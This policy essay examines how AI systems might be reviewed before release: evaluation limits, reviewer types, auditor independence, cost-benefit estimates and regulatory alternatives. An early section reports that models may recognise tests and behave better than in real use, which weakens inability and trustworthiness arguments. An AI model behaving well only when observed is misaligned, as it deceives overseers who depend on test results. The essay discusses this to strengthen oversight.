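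A reviewer could mostly assess Design C using queries, the bank's settings and the software supplier's documents, but would need much deeper access to check whether the frontier model inside it has a dangerous ability.

### Models that recognise tests

A model may notice that it is being tested and behave better than it would in real use. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, raised this concern about Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model rarely deceived anyone in the tests, but Apollo couldn't be sure whether this was because it was honest or because it had realised it was being tested.

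More tests of the same kind won't solve this. If a model behaves well whenever it recognises a test, 24,000 passed tests are no more informative about real use than 24. Reviewers can make tests more realistic, for example by using real tasks from the past. They can also check the model's reasoning or internals for signs that it recognises the test, but these methods have the weaknesses described above.

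The problem is serious for inability and trustworthiness arguments, because both rely on how the model behaves in tests. It matters much less for control arguments, because a reviewer can check them without needing the model to misbehave. In the bank example, a person can use the agent's permissions to try to steal the money. But a person may not think of everything a very capable model would try, so this test is more convincing for a bank's payment limit than for a complicated piece of software.

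### Do test results carry over to real use?

*Beyond Benchmarks* (Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues, 2025) argues that test results can't justify an AI system the way crash tests justify a car. A car that protects its passengers in a crash at 50 kilometres an hour should also protect them at 30, because physics explains how speed affects the force of a crash. Drug trials similarly depend on theories about how traits such as body weight change a drug's effect. Deep learning, the method behind today's AI models, has no comparable theory, so nobody can tell which untested cases will resemble the tested ones.

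Their example is a talking toy that must refuse dangerous requests. In a small test set, every dangerous request happens to contain the word "help" and no safe one does. The toy could pass by refusing whenever it hears "help", and then answer a dangerous request that doesn't contain the word. They argue that no set of tests, however large, can rule out a hidden shortcut like this.

I think the objection is too strong for a narrow use. A pollster can estimate how a country will vote from a random sample without a theory of why people vote as they do. Similarly, if the 24,000 test invoices are a fair sample of next month's, the 3/*n* bound holds even if nobody understands the model. The toy's test questions, by contrast, weren't a fair sample of what children say. Drug regulators also approve drugs they don't fully understand, and Stanovsky and colleagues concede that approved drugs have unexplained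 side effects.

But a random sample doesn't protect against a fraudster, who will look for the rare invoice that fools the agent. It also becomes less useful when conditions change, for example if the hospital merges with one with different suppliers. Both problems are reasons to rely on the bank's limits. An engineer can explain why the bank will refuse a payment of $6,000, so this part of the case does rest on a causal theory.

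The objection is much stronger for a frontier model, because a reviewer can't take a fair sample of everything people might ask it to do. Predicting a new model's behaviour from smaller ones is similarly uncertain. In August, OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold while it studied models' behaviour and tested safeguards in smaller runs. That was a sensible precaution, but the results are reassuring only if the larger model behaves like the smaller ones.

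Stanovsky and colleagues conclude that a person should approve what AI does in high-risk uses, which would rule out Design C if a regulator considered payments high-risk. Human approval also needs testing, and the reviewer would have to keep planting forged invoices after approving the feature, in case the clerks become less careful.

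## Who should carry out the review?

Somebody has to plant the forged invoices, try to get round the bank's limits and look for holes in the safety case. That could be a government institute such as AISI, a private auditor with a licence, an outside evaluator who works inside the company, or a panel of independent experts. As things stood in December 2026, they compared roughly like this:

| Reviewer | Skill | Access | Independence | Speed | Power to stop a release |
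|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government institute | High in the UK, doubtful in the US | Mostly voluntary | Free of the industry, but not of politics | About a month in most proposals | Only if a law grants it |
| Licensed private auditor | Scarce | Whatever the law or contract allows | Weak if the developer chooses and pays | Fast if there are enough auditors | Can refuse a certificate |
| Embedded evaluator | High | Best of the four | At risk from closeness to staff | Fastest, since the work starts during training | None so far |
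| Expert panel | Broad | Mainly documents | Good if members have no stake | Slow, since members have other jobs | Usually only advises |

### Government institutes

AISI has shown that a government can hire people who are good at testing frontier models. But it has no legal right to see an American model before release, and in 2026 it temporarily lost early access. NDTV Profit carried a Bloomberg report that the Trump administration had told OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold their models until US authorities judged them secure. Anthropic didn't give AISI the latest version of its Mythos model and didn't explain why.

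About a month after the restriction came to light, the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that AISI would again be able to test models before release. Asked whether the arrangement would last, he said a country that relies on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". The US rules are secret. One question raised in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Conner, 2026) is whether developers may share models with foreign governments at all.

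The American counterpart to AISI is in worse shape. It began as the US AI Safety Institute and has changed its name twice, most recently to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026). A former White House official now at OpenAI wrote in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* that the government fired the institute's new head within days of hiring him. The rest of the staff were reportedly under a stop-work order for much of the crisis over Mythos.

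The US government can still stop a release, as the June export restrictions showed, but nobody outside it knows what a developer must do to avoid that. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI Framework*, De Mooy (2026) accepts that reviewing models before release is reasonable, but objects that officials did so for about two months without published criteria or deadlines. She points out that export rules for encryption have long had public thresholds, such as key length, while officials kept their assessment methods classified. A regulator could do the same with autonomy, for example by publishing which permissions trigger a review but not the tests.

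Several bills would give the government's power a firmer legal basis. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three that would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. One of them, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would require approval before every release of an advanced model.

Another bill, from Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, would give the National Security Agency 30 days to review a model, with a possible 30-day extension. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the developer could release the model if the government missed its deadline. Congress abolished this kind of automatic approval for drugs in 1962, and it would be riskier still with an agency short of experts.

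Gottheimer says outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviewers. He is probably right about classified cyber weapons, but a reviewer doesn't need a clearance to judge whether an agent that processes invoices needs web access.

### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed outside evaluators in the company, and Sam Altman pledged the same for OpenAI. An embedded evaluator can see a model during training and talk to the people doing the work. Such access might have helped before the Hugging Face breach, when OpenAI's own staff missed the warning signs.

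Six days after Amodei's pledge, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations, including Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They want companies to accept at least these terms:

- The company doesn't own the evaluator, do other significant business with it, or make any payment depend on the findings.
- Several organisations with different expertise take part, and they can say where they disagree.
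- Evaluators publish their methods, findings and terms of access, after a time-limited process for removing sensitive material. They can also go straight to the board.
- The company can't punish an unflattering report with a lawsuit, and the evaluator's funding is safe.
- Evaluators get the same access as senior employees who do similar work.

Some of the signatories run organisations that could get this work, so they would benefit if there were more of it. But the conditions would apply to them too, and most are stricter than the ones evaluators have usually worked under.

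Under these conditions, an evaluator who found that a model was dangerous could warn the board and eventually the public, but could not stop the company from releasing it.

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a November proposal, would instead put federal examiners inside the companies. They would have full access to facilities and models, and would check safeguards while developers build each model. Federal agencies would first have six months to publish a scale of hazard levels and the safeguards required at each. The proposal names no author, so it's hard to judge whose interests are behind it.

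The government would presumably pay these examiners, which removes one conflict of interest. But bank supervision, one of the proposal's models, has a poor record of keeping examiners independent of the companies they oversee. After the 2008 crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor, to find out what its supervisors had missed. His 2009 report described examiners who deferred to the banks where they were stationed, and one person he interviewed had seen this happen within three weeks on the job.

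The proposal also limits the examiners to national security and keeps them out of business decisions. They could ask whether an agent's web access was dangerous, but a developer could reasonably object if they asked whether customers needed it. The proposal doesn't explicitly let them halt a release.

### The White House accord

Press reports use "White House accord" for the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement, List Four Steps On Frontier Responsibilities* (2026) gives the full title as "White House Accord on Super Intelligence: Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". President Trump signed it on 29 September with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, and a representative of OpenAI. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) names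 Sam Altman as the representative, but NDTV Profit and Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* name OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

Each company promised four layers of control. It will monitor its models' abilities and behaviour, and an internal team will check that this monitoring works. An independent external auditor will then assess the controls, and a committee of independent board members will receive reports from both the internal team and the auditor. Because these reports go directly to the board, managers would find it harder to hide a bad one.

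Auditors judge a company's controls, so a company could get a clean audit for carefully monitoring an agent that did not need to be autonomous.

The accord doesn't set penalties, say who chooses the auditor or specify what standard the auditor applies. The libertarian Cato Institute likes that the choice of auditor is left open, since companies can pick one without waiting for the government to license it. Cato suggests that the Federal Trade Commission could punish a company for breaking a public promise, but complains that nobody knows whether a clean audit protects a company from legal action or which agency decides whether controls are "robust".

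Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's Super Intelligence Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. A company rushing to meet that deadline may well hire whoever is available and easy to work with.

### Auditors with a licence

Some states want audits that don't depend on developers' promises. Illinois' SB 315 calls for annual audits from 2028. California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have let the state authorise private organisations to certify AI models, and would have given developers of certified models some protection in lawsuits over harm. A related California bill, AB 1405, would set up a state register of AI auditors and a way to report auditors' misconduct. A register is weaker than a licence, because an auditor can sign up without proving any skill.

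Annual audits are better suited to checking a company's procedures than its products. If the auditor visits each January and the developer releases a new agent in February, customers may use it for 11 months before the auditor returns. A justification requirement would need a review before each release, plus the annual audit to check whether the company keeps its commitments.

Federal law could also interfere with state audit requirements. The FRONTIER Act as introduced would have barred states from adding new duties on third-party audits, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic Leadership* (2026). Illinois' audits would be more likely to survive under Representative Trahan's revision.

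A more immediate problem is finding auditors. In June the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticised a proposed federal framework because its audits relied on a network of certified assessors that didn't exist yet. Singer and colleagues likewise think California must strengthen its system for evaluating models. Hatheway (2026) argues in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that most people capable of evaluating frontier systems work for the companies that build them.

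There doesn't seem to be a published count of qualified reviewers, but we can roughly estimate how many might be needed. Barrett and colleagues spent about four person-months on one argument from DeepMind. If six developers each release six models a year, and each model's safety case has three such arguments, reviewing them all at that rate would take 432 person-months a year, or 36 people working full time. Governments and nonprofits could probably find that many, though they would have to compete with AI companies' salaries.

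Reviewing products built on the models would take far more people than reviewing the models themselves. If suppliers released 10,000 new agents a year and each took one person a week to review, the work would occupy more than 200 people. These reviewers wouldn't need to be experts on frontier models, since they would mostly check payment limits, permissions and test records. Private auditors make more sense for this work than for reviewing the models.

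The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) would start with government examiners and add accredited private ones only when there is a market that can resist capture, meaning it won't end up serving the companies it checks. This order makes sense for frontier models, provided the government hires the examiners.

### Panels of experts

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, made the 2026 proposal closest to an expert panel. He wants a standards body with a board of technical experts, most of them independent, to test frontier models for dangerous abilities. According to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*, developers would at first volunteer their models up to 30 days before release. Later, models would have to pass the tests before deployment in the US. Amodei prefers a federal agency with legal power to block unsafe models, although Anthropic's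 draft bill would leave that decision to a judge.

Technical experts can judge whether a model is dangerous, but they may know little about whether a hospital needs it. A panel could include someone who has run an accounts department, or a doctor if the product prescribes drugs. Utah's medical board might have raised its objections before the Doctronic pilot began if the state had asked it. Panels are slow and can't run thousands of tests, so they work best when someone else has done the testing and they only have to interpret the results.

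### When the developer pays

An outside auditor is more independent than the Boeing employees who checked the 737 MAX for the regulator, but a developer that chooses and pays its auditor can hire a different one after a bad report.

Credit ratings provide unusually clean evidence that it matters who pays the reviewer. Investors paid for bond ratings until 1970, when Moody's started charging the companies that issued the bonds. Its rival Standard & Poor's did the same in 1974. In *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. Moody's gave higher ratings on average while it was the only one charging issuers, and the gap disappeared once Standard & Poor's charged them too.

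There is also good evidence that the problem can be reduced. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. These auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particles in smoke, when the true figure was 59%. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment with 473 plants. For about half of the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and measured some of the chimneys again. Those auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant was within the limit, and the plants cut their pollution.

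The researchers changed several things at once, so it's unclear which change helped most. Measuring smoke is also easier than judging a safety case, where an auditor who wants to please the client can defend a lenient judgment as a matter of opinion. But a regulator can repeat parts of an AI review almost as easily as a smoke measurement. If an auditor reports that clerks caught 50% of the planted forgeries, the regulator can check that figure by planting more and counting how many the clerks catch.

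Random assignment requires several auditors who can do the job. A regulator could find them for invoice agents, but perhaps only two or three organisations can test a frontier model's knowledge of viruses. Adding reviewers also exposes the developer's secrets to more people.

Pooled fees are easier to arrange. Companies on the US stock market already pay a levy to fund the board that oversees their auditors. Hassabis would have AI developers fund his standards body, and Representative Pramila Jayapal would fund a federal authority from the fees companies pay for a charter (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies*, 2026). A pool stops any one developer from rewarding a friendly reviewer, but the whole industry could still underfund a strict one, so the law should set the fees and make them compulsory.

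US law makes the partner who leads a company's financial audit step down after five years. Five years is too long for AI, but rotating reviewers every few months would waste much of the time they spend learning how a system works. A company could replace part of an embedded review team each year, so that some reviewers always know the system and none stay long enough to see the company's staff as colleagues.

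Liability gives an auditor a reason to be careful even when the client is paying. In 2015 Standard & Poor's agreed to pay about $1.4 billion to settle claims that it had inflated its ratings of mortgage investments. But the settlement came more than six years after the financial crisis, and a small nonprofit could never pay that much. If evaluators had to cover every loss from a model they had approved, most would refuse the work. It would be better to hold them liable only for careless or dishonest reviews, and to require them to carry insurance.

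Someone should check whether the chosen remedy works. *Congress moves at tech pace* explains that the FRONTIER Act would have the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, report every year on whether AI auditors remain independent of the industry.

### How much checking is behind a certificate?

Two auditors can both report that a model is safe even if one spent a week sending it questions and the other spent three months with full access. In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Miles Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels" to show how thorough an audit was. At the lowest level, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time and accept a fair amount of information without verifying it. At the highest, they check continuously, using methods that should work even if the company is trying to deceive them. Brundage and colleagues recommend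 level 1 as a general baseline and level 2 as a near-term aim for the most advanced developers.

Brundage runs AVERI, an institute that, according to AP, supports mandatory audits for all frontier developers. The levels would still be useful to someone who disagrees with him, because a regulator could match the level to the claim. The supplier of Design C might need only a basic audit to show that the bank blocks payments above $5,000, since the auditor can test that directly. A frontier developer that claims its model won't deceive anyone would need a much higher level, because the company controls nearly all the evidence.

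The reviewers could then divide the work. For Design C, the regulator could pick a licensed auditor at random, pay it from a pooled fund and repeat a few of its tests. For the frontier model inside it, a government institute could test for dangerous abilities with help from embedded evaluators, while a panel judged the developer's reasons for including those abilities. The final decision should rest with a public authority that publishes its reasons and can block a release, since none of the other reviewers can stop a company determined to release its model.

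## Would the requirement do more good than harm?

A reviewer can make two kinds of mistake: approving a harmful model or refusing a harmless one. Drug regulators have made both, and slow approval has cost lives as well as saved them. Review pays for itself when

*p* × *d* × *H* > *C* + (1 − *p*) × *f* × *B*

where

- *p* is the chance that a model is seriously harmful
- *d* is the share of harmful models that the reviewer catches
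- *H* is the harm avoided by catching one, minus any benefit the model would have brought
- *C* is the cost of review and delay
- *f* is the share of harmless models that the reviewer wrongly refuses
- *B* is the benefit lost with each wrongful refusal.

Suppose, using invented figures, that *p* is 1%, *H* is $50 billion, *C* is $100 million, *f* is 2% and *B* is $5 billion. Wrongful refusals then cost an average of $99 million per model, which brings the right-hand side to $199 million. A perfect reviewer would avoid an average of 1% of $50 billion, or $500 million, per model. A reviewer therefore has to catch about 40% of harmful models to break even.

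### What nobody knows

The answer depends heavily on *p*:

| Chance that a model is seriously harmful | Share the reviewer must catch |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | Review can't pay for itself |
| 0.5% | 80% |
| 1% | 40% |
| 2% | 20% |
| 5% | 8% |

Below about 0.4%, even a perfect reviewer would cost more than they saved.

The record so far doesn't tightly limit estimates of how often frontier models would cause a disaster. According to the law firm Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the incidents that leading developers recently disclosed involved no damage above $1 billion and no widespread deaths. But even if developers had released 100 frontier models without a disaster, the true rate could still be up to 3% under the 3/*n* rule. That range includes rates low enough that review would waste money and rates high enough that catching 13% of harmful models would justify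 it. Newer models can also do more damage than the ones in the record.

The share of dangerous models that reviewers would catch is just as uncertain, because nobody finds out what a refused model would have done. A regulator could train some models with hidden flaws and count how many the reviewers find, but planted flaws may be easier to find than unexpected ones.

The catch rate also depends on funding. In *Check Before Launch*, Sexton (2026) supports mandatory review but says the US government's testing centre can't assess models systematically on its $15 million budget. That budget would provide about $417,000 per model for the 36 models a year assumed earlier for six developers.

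AEI's *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* argues that certification gives "at most a false sense of security", because developers can't eliminate failures even in their own models. If customers became less careful with approved models, and each missed model did 10% more harm as a result, the reviewer would have to catch 45% of harmful models, rather than 40%, for the requirement to do more good than harm.

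### The price of waiting

Castro (2026) points out in *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety* that safety reviews of new aircraft take five to nine years, whereas AI developers often replace their models within months.

Even a short delay could be too expensive. If a model brings $5 billion of benefits in the year before a better one replaces it, each day of delay costs about $14 million. The $100 million in the example would cover only about a week. A 30-day delay would cost about $410 million, which is more than the review would save even if the reviewer made no mistakes.

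So most of the review would have to happen while the developer is still training and testing the model. Carpenter and Ezell note that the main cost of approval regulation comes from the required experiments, not the regulator's decision. AI developers already run many safety tests, so *C* should include only the tests that the requirement adds.

The reviewer can also reduce the cost of mistakes by refusing a feature instead of the whole model. If turning off unsupervised web access loses $200 million of benefits rather than $5 billion, the reviewer needs to catch only about 21% of harmful models. This assumes that turning off the feature prevents as much harm as refusing the model.

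Review is easier to justify for the hospital's Design C. Suppose that 5% of such agents have a flaw that would lose $1 million, each review costs $5,000, and reviewers wrongly refuse 2% of good agents, each worth $100,000. Reviewers would need to catch only about 14% of the flawed agents for review to break even, which seems achievable by testing the bank's limits.

### Startups and foreign rivals

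AEI also warns that companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI can absorb compliance costs much more easily than startups can. A $100 million review takes 0.5% of a $20 billion research budget but 10% of a $1 billion one. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Khan (2026) compares evaluations and audits to a tollbooth that a startup reaches just as it becomes a frontier developer.

A high threshold would exempt most startups. According to Baker Botts, Anthropic's framework would cover a developer of very large models only if its yearly AI revenue exceeded $500 million or its yearly AI research budget exceeded $1 billion. But a rule for finished agents would also cover the hospital's supplier, which might have only ten employees. The supplier could survive a $5,000 fee, but a six-month wait for review might ruin it.

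Castro also worries that American developers would have to meet the requirement while foreign ones kept producing frontier models, including some that anyone can download. A country can apply its rules to every model sold there, so a developer that moved abroad would still face review of the models it sold in the United States. Rivals also have their own controls. The James Madison Institute, which opposes vetting, notes that the Chinese government already has a veto over which AI products its citizens can use.

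However, criminals can still download a foreign model. If attackers would still cause half of a refused model's harm by using a substitute, *H* falls to $25 billion and the reviewer has to catch 80% of harmful models. Substitution weakens the case for reviewing dangerous knowledge more than the case for reviewing autonomy. If OpenAI had kept its agents off the internet in July, no foreign model would have attacked Hugging Face instead just because one was available.

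### Power over speech

Castro sees AI models as closer to publishing than to medicine, and the US has long rejected government approval of publications in advance. The Cato Institute fears that a president could use safety powers to punish a company whose model seems "too woke". An official who can hold up a company's revenue can also demand concessions unrelated to safety.

The June export restrictions make this worry credible. The Cato Institute reports that the restrictions barred foreign nationals, including those living in the US, from using Anthropic's models. Anthropic found the ban so hard to enforce that it shut the models down. Officials relied on verbal evidence, without an expert report, and Anthropic had to negotiate privately to get the restrictions lifted. Emil Michael, vice chair of the White House's AI task force, has since said the government would probably use such controls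 again on a company that doesn't "cooperate".

But the government did all this without a justification requirement. The Cato Institute calls approval processes like the FDA's "deeply flawed", yet accepts that one created by Congress would have to give public reasons and allow appeals. It wants Congress to write a law that covers only significant risks and limits the regulator. Its criticism therefore counts more against secret, informal vetting than against a narrow law with published tests.

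Autonomy is fairly easy to regulate without restricting speech, because a rule about whether an agent may send money doesn't depend on the opinions it expresses. Generality is harder, because asking a developer why its model covers virology is a bit like asking a publisher why it sells a virology textbook. In comments on another bill, the Cato Institute suggested limiting obligations to listed catastrophic harms, and a regulator could do the same here. If officials could instead demand a reason for every subject a chatbot discusses, they would have a lot of power over speech.

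### Rules that go out of date

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) shows how quickly a technical threshold can become outdated. A California bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024 would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. That same month, OpenAI released o1, which performs better with more time to think. Its smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics but almost certainly fell below the threshold.

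Counting the operations is also becoming harder. Developers have to decide whether to include computation that produced artificial training data, or a failed training run that they restarted. If a model keeps learning while customers use it, developers may have to include that computation too.

Definitions can take years to settle. Khan points out that four years after Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents, a reportable incident still had no settled definition. A law may also outlive its usefulness, since laws without an expiry date tend to stay on the books, according to Lawfare.

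A duty to give reasons should stay useful longer than a fixed technical rule, because the developer has to write a new argument for each product. The law could leave the thresholds to a regulator and make them expire every two years. But Khan warns that a body that updates its own standards is always open to influence from the most technically capable party, and here that would usually be a frontier developer. Public consultation would help, but it would slow the updates.

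### Paying for harm afterwards

Instead of reviewing models, a country could make companies pay for the harm they cause, as Aguirre proposes to do until detailed rules are ready. In *Regulating Multifunctionality*, Coglianese and Crum (2025) see an advantage in this because a regulator doesn't have to predict what will go wrong. But a victim may struggle to prove which company caused the harm or that anyone could have foreseen it. Few developers could pay for a $50 billion disaster.

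Relying on existing law has another problem. According to Just Security, the industry resists new AI laws by arguing that general laws are enough, then argues in court that those laws don't apply to AI.

Countries can use both approval and liability. Carpenter and Ezell note that the two exist side by side in many industries. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that would similarly combine a duty of care with a power to block models.

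### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose that the law regulate large developers rather than particular models or uses. Their sample rule applies to companies that spend more than $1 billion a year developing broadly capable AI. A company's spending is easier for a legislator to track than its training methods, and it changes less often.

They compare AI companies to banks. A drug that has left the factory rarely becomes riskier because of something its maker does later, but a failure inside a bank can suddenly make a safe product dangerous. An AI developer can similarly create risks that a review of one model would miss. For example, it might have a highly autonomous agent with no knowledge of biological weapons and a weaker model with that knowledge. Each could pass its own review, but the two would be dangerous together.

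A company could try to avoid the rule by splitting its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and bank regulators already know how to treat related companies as one, and that so few companies are at the frontier that such tricks would be obvious. Dangerous abilities could also spread to much smaller developers, and Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that they don't know how best to regulate those developers.

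This approach doesn't replace a justification requirement, because it mainly settles who has to follow the rules. Ball and Ramakrishnan leave open whether the duties should be as light as publishing information or as heavy as nuclear regulation. They suggest that a large developer could disclose any major decision that could add serious risk, whether or not it involves a "new model". A justification requirement could build on this by making the developer also give reasons for the decision. OpenAI would then have had to justify letting its research agents run unmonitored, even though it never planned to release the model behind them.

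The hospital's supplier would be far too small for such a rule to cover, so Design C would still need its own rule.

### Leashes

In *Leashes, not guardrails*, Coglianese and Crum (2025) object to fixed rules because AI has too many uses and changes too fast for a regulator to know in advance what developers should do. They prefer management-based regulation, in which each company writes a plan for finding and controlling its risks, follows it, and updates it as it learns more. Government inspectors or private auditors then check the plan and how the company carries it out.

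Coglianese and Crum call this a leash because it allows movement but requires somebody to hold on. In one of their examples of harm from AI, a self-driving car in Arizona in 2018 detected a woman 5.6 seconds before hitting and killing her, while the person supposed to be monitoring the road was allegedly watching television on a phone. Regulators can also become inattentive, and they say regulators will need enough money and skilled staff to stay vigilant.

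Their argument is strongest for general models. They accept that a performance test can work for a narrow task such as automatic braking, and testing Design C on invoices is similar. A justification requirement already has some of the flexibility they want, since the developer chooses how to argue its case. But a company could follow an excellent plan for monitoring an agent's web access without asking whether the agent needs the web. A regulator could fix this by requiring the company to name in its plan the safer designs it considered and explain why it rejected them.

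### Publishing reasons without approval

A lighter duty would make developers publish their reasons for each risky feature but let them release the product without permission. Khan notes that many companies already publish safety reports that Congress could use as templates, so companies could start soon. Such a law might also be easier to pass. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that the strictest state bills failed, while modest ones close to existing industry practice became law.

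Publication avoids wrongful refusals and costs much less. Suppose that it costs $5 million per model and leads developers to fix or withhold 25% of harmful models, because they notice a problem while writing or because customers and researchers object in time. Approval catches 60%, and the other figures stay the same:

| Chance that a model is seriously harmful | Net benefit of approval, per model | Net benefit of publication, per model |
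|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | −$170 million | $7.5 million |
| 1% | $101 million | $120 million |
| 5% | $1.3 billion | $620 million |

With these guesses, publication is better than approval if the chance of serious harm is below about 1.1%. At a 5% chance, publication provides less than half the benefit of approval, but it does much less damage if the danger turns out to be small.

Publication also avoids a problem with barriers to release. Helen Toner of Georgetown University, quoted by the advocacy group Encode, says that many of the most worrying risks come from how companies use models internally, and that such barriers would lengthen the time when outsiders can't examine the models.

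The 25% could easily be too optimistic. Khan objects that under OpenAI's proposal for a federal law, a developer would write its own safety framework and report, then decide what to leave out for security or commercial reasons. The yearly audit would check whether the developer followed its framework, not whether the report was complete. She suggests giving a regulator the full version and letting someone else settle disputes over what the public can see.

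Even a complete report might not change what a developer releases. Anthropic, which would have to follow such a rule, says that transparency alone isn't enough for advanced AI (Anthropic, 2026). A developer could publish a poor reason for giving an agent web access and release the agent the same day. If the model has open weights, nobody can recall it after people object.

Publishing the reasons might keep most of the benefit for Design C, if the hospital reads them and can insist on a payment limit before it buys. But outsiders whom a frontier model might harm can't protect themselves by refusing a contract, and they may lack the expertise or access to tell whether the published reasons are true.
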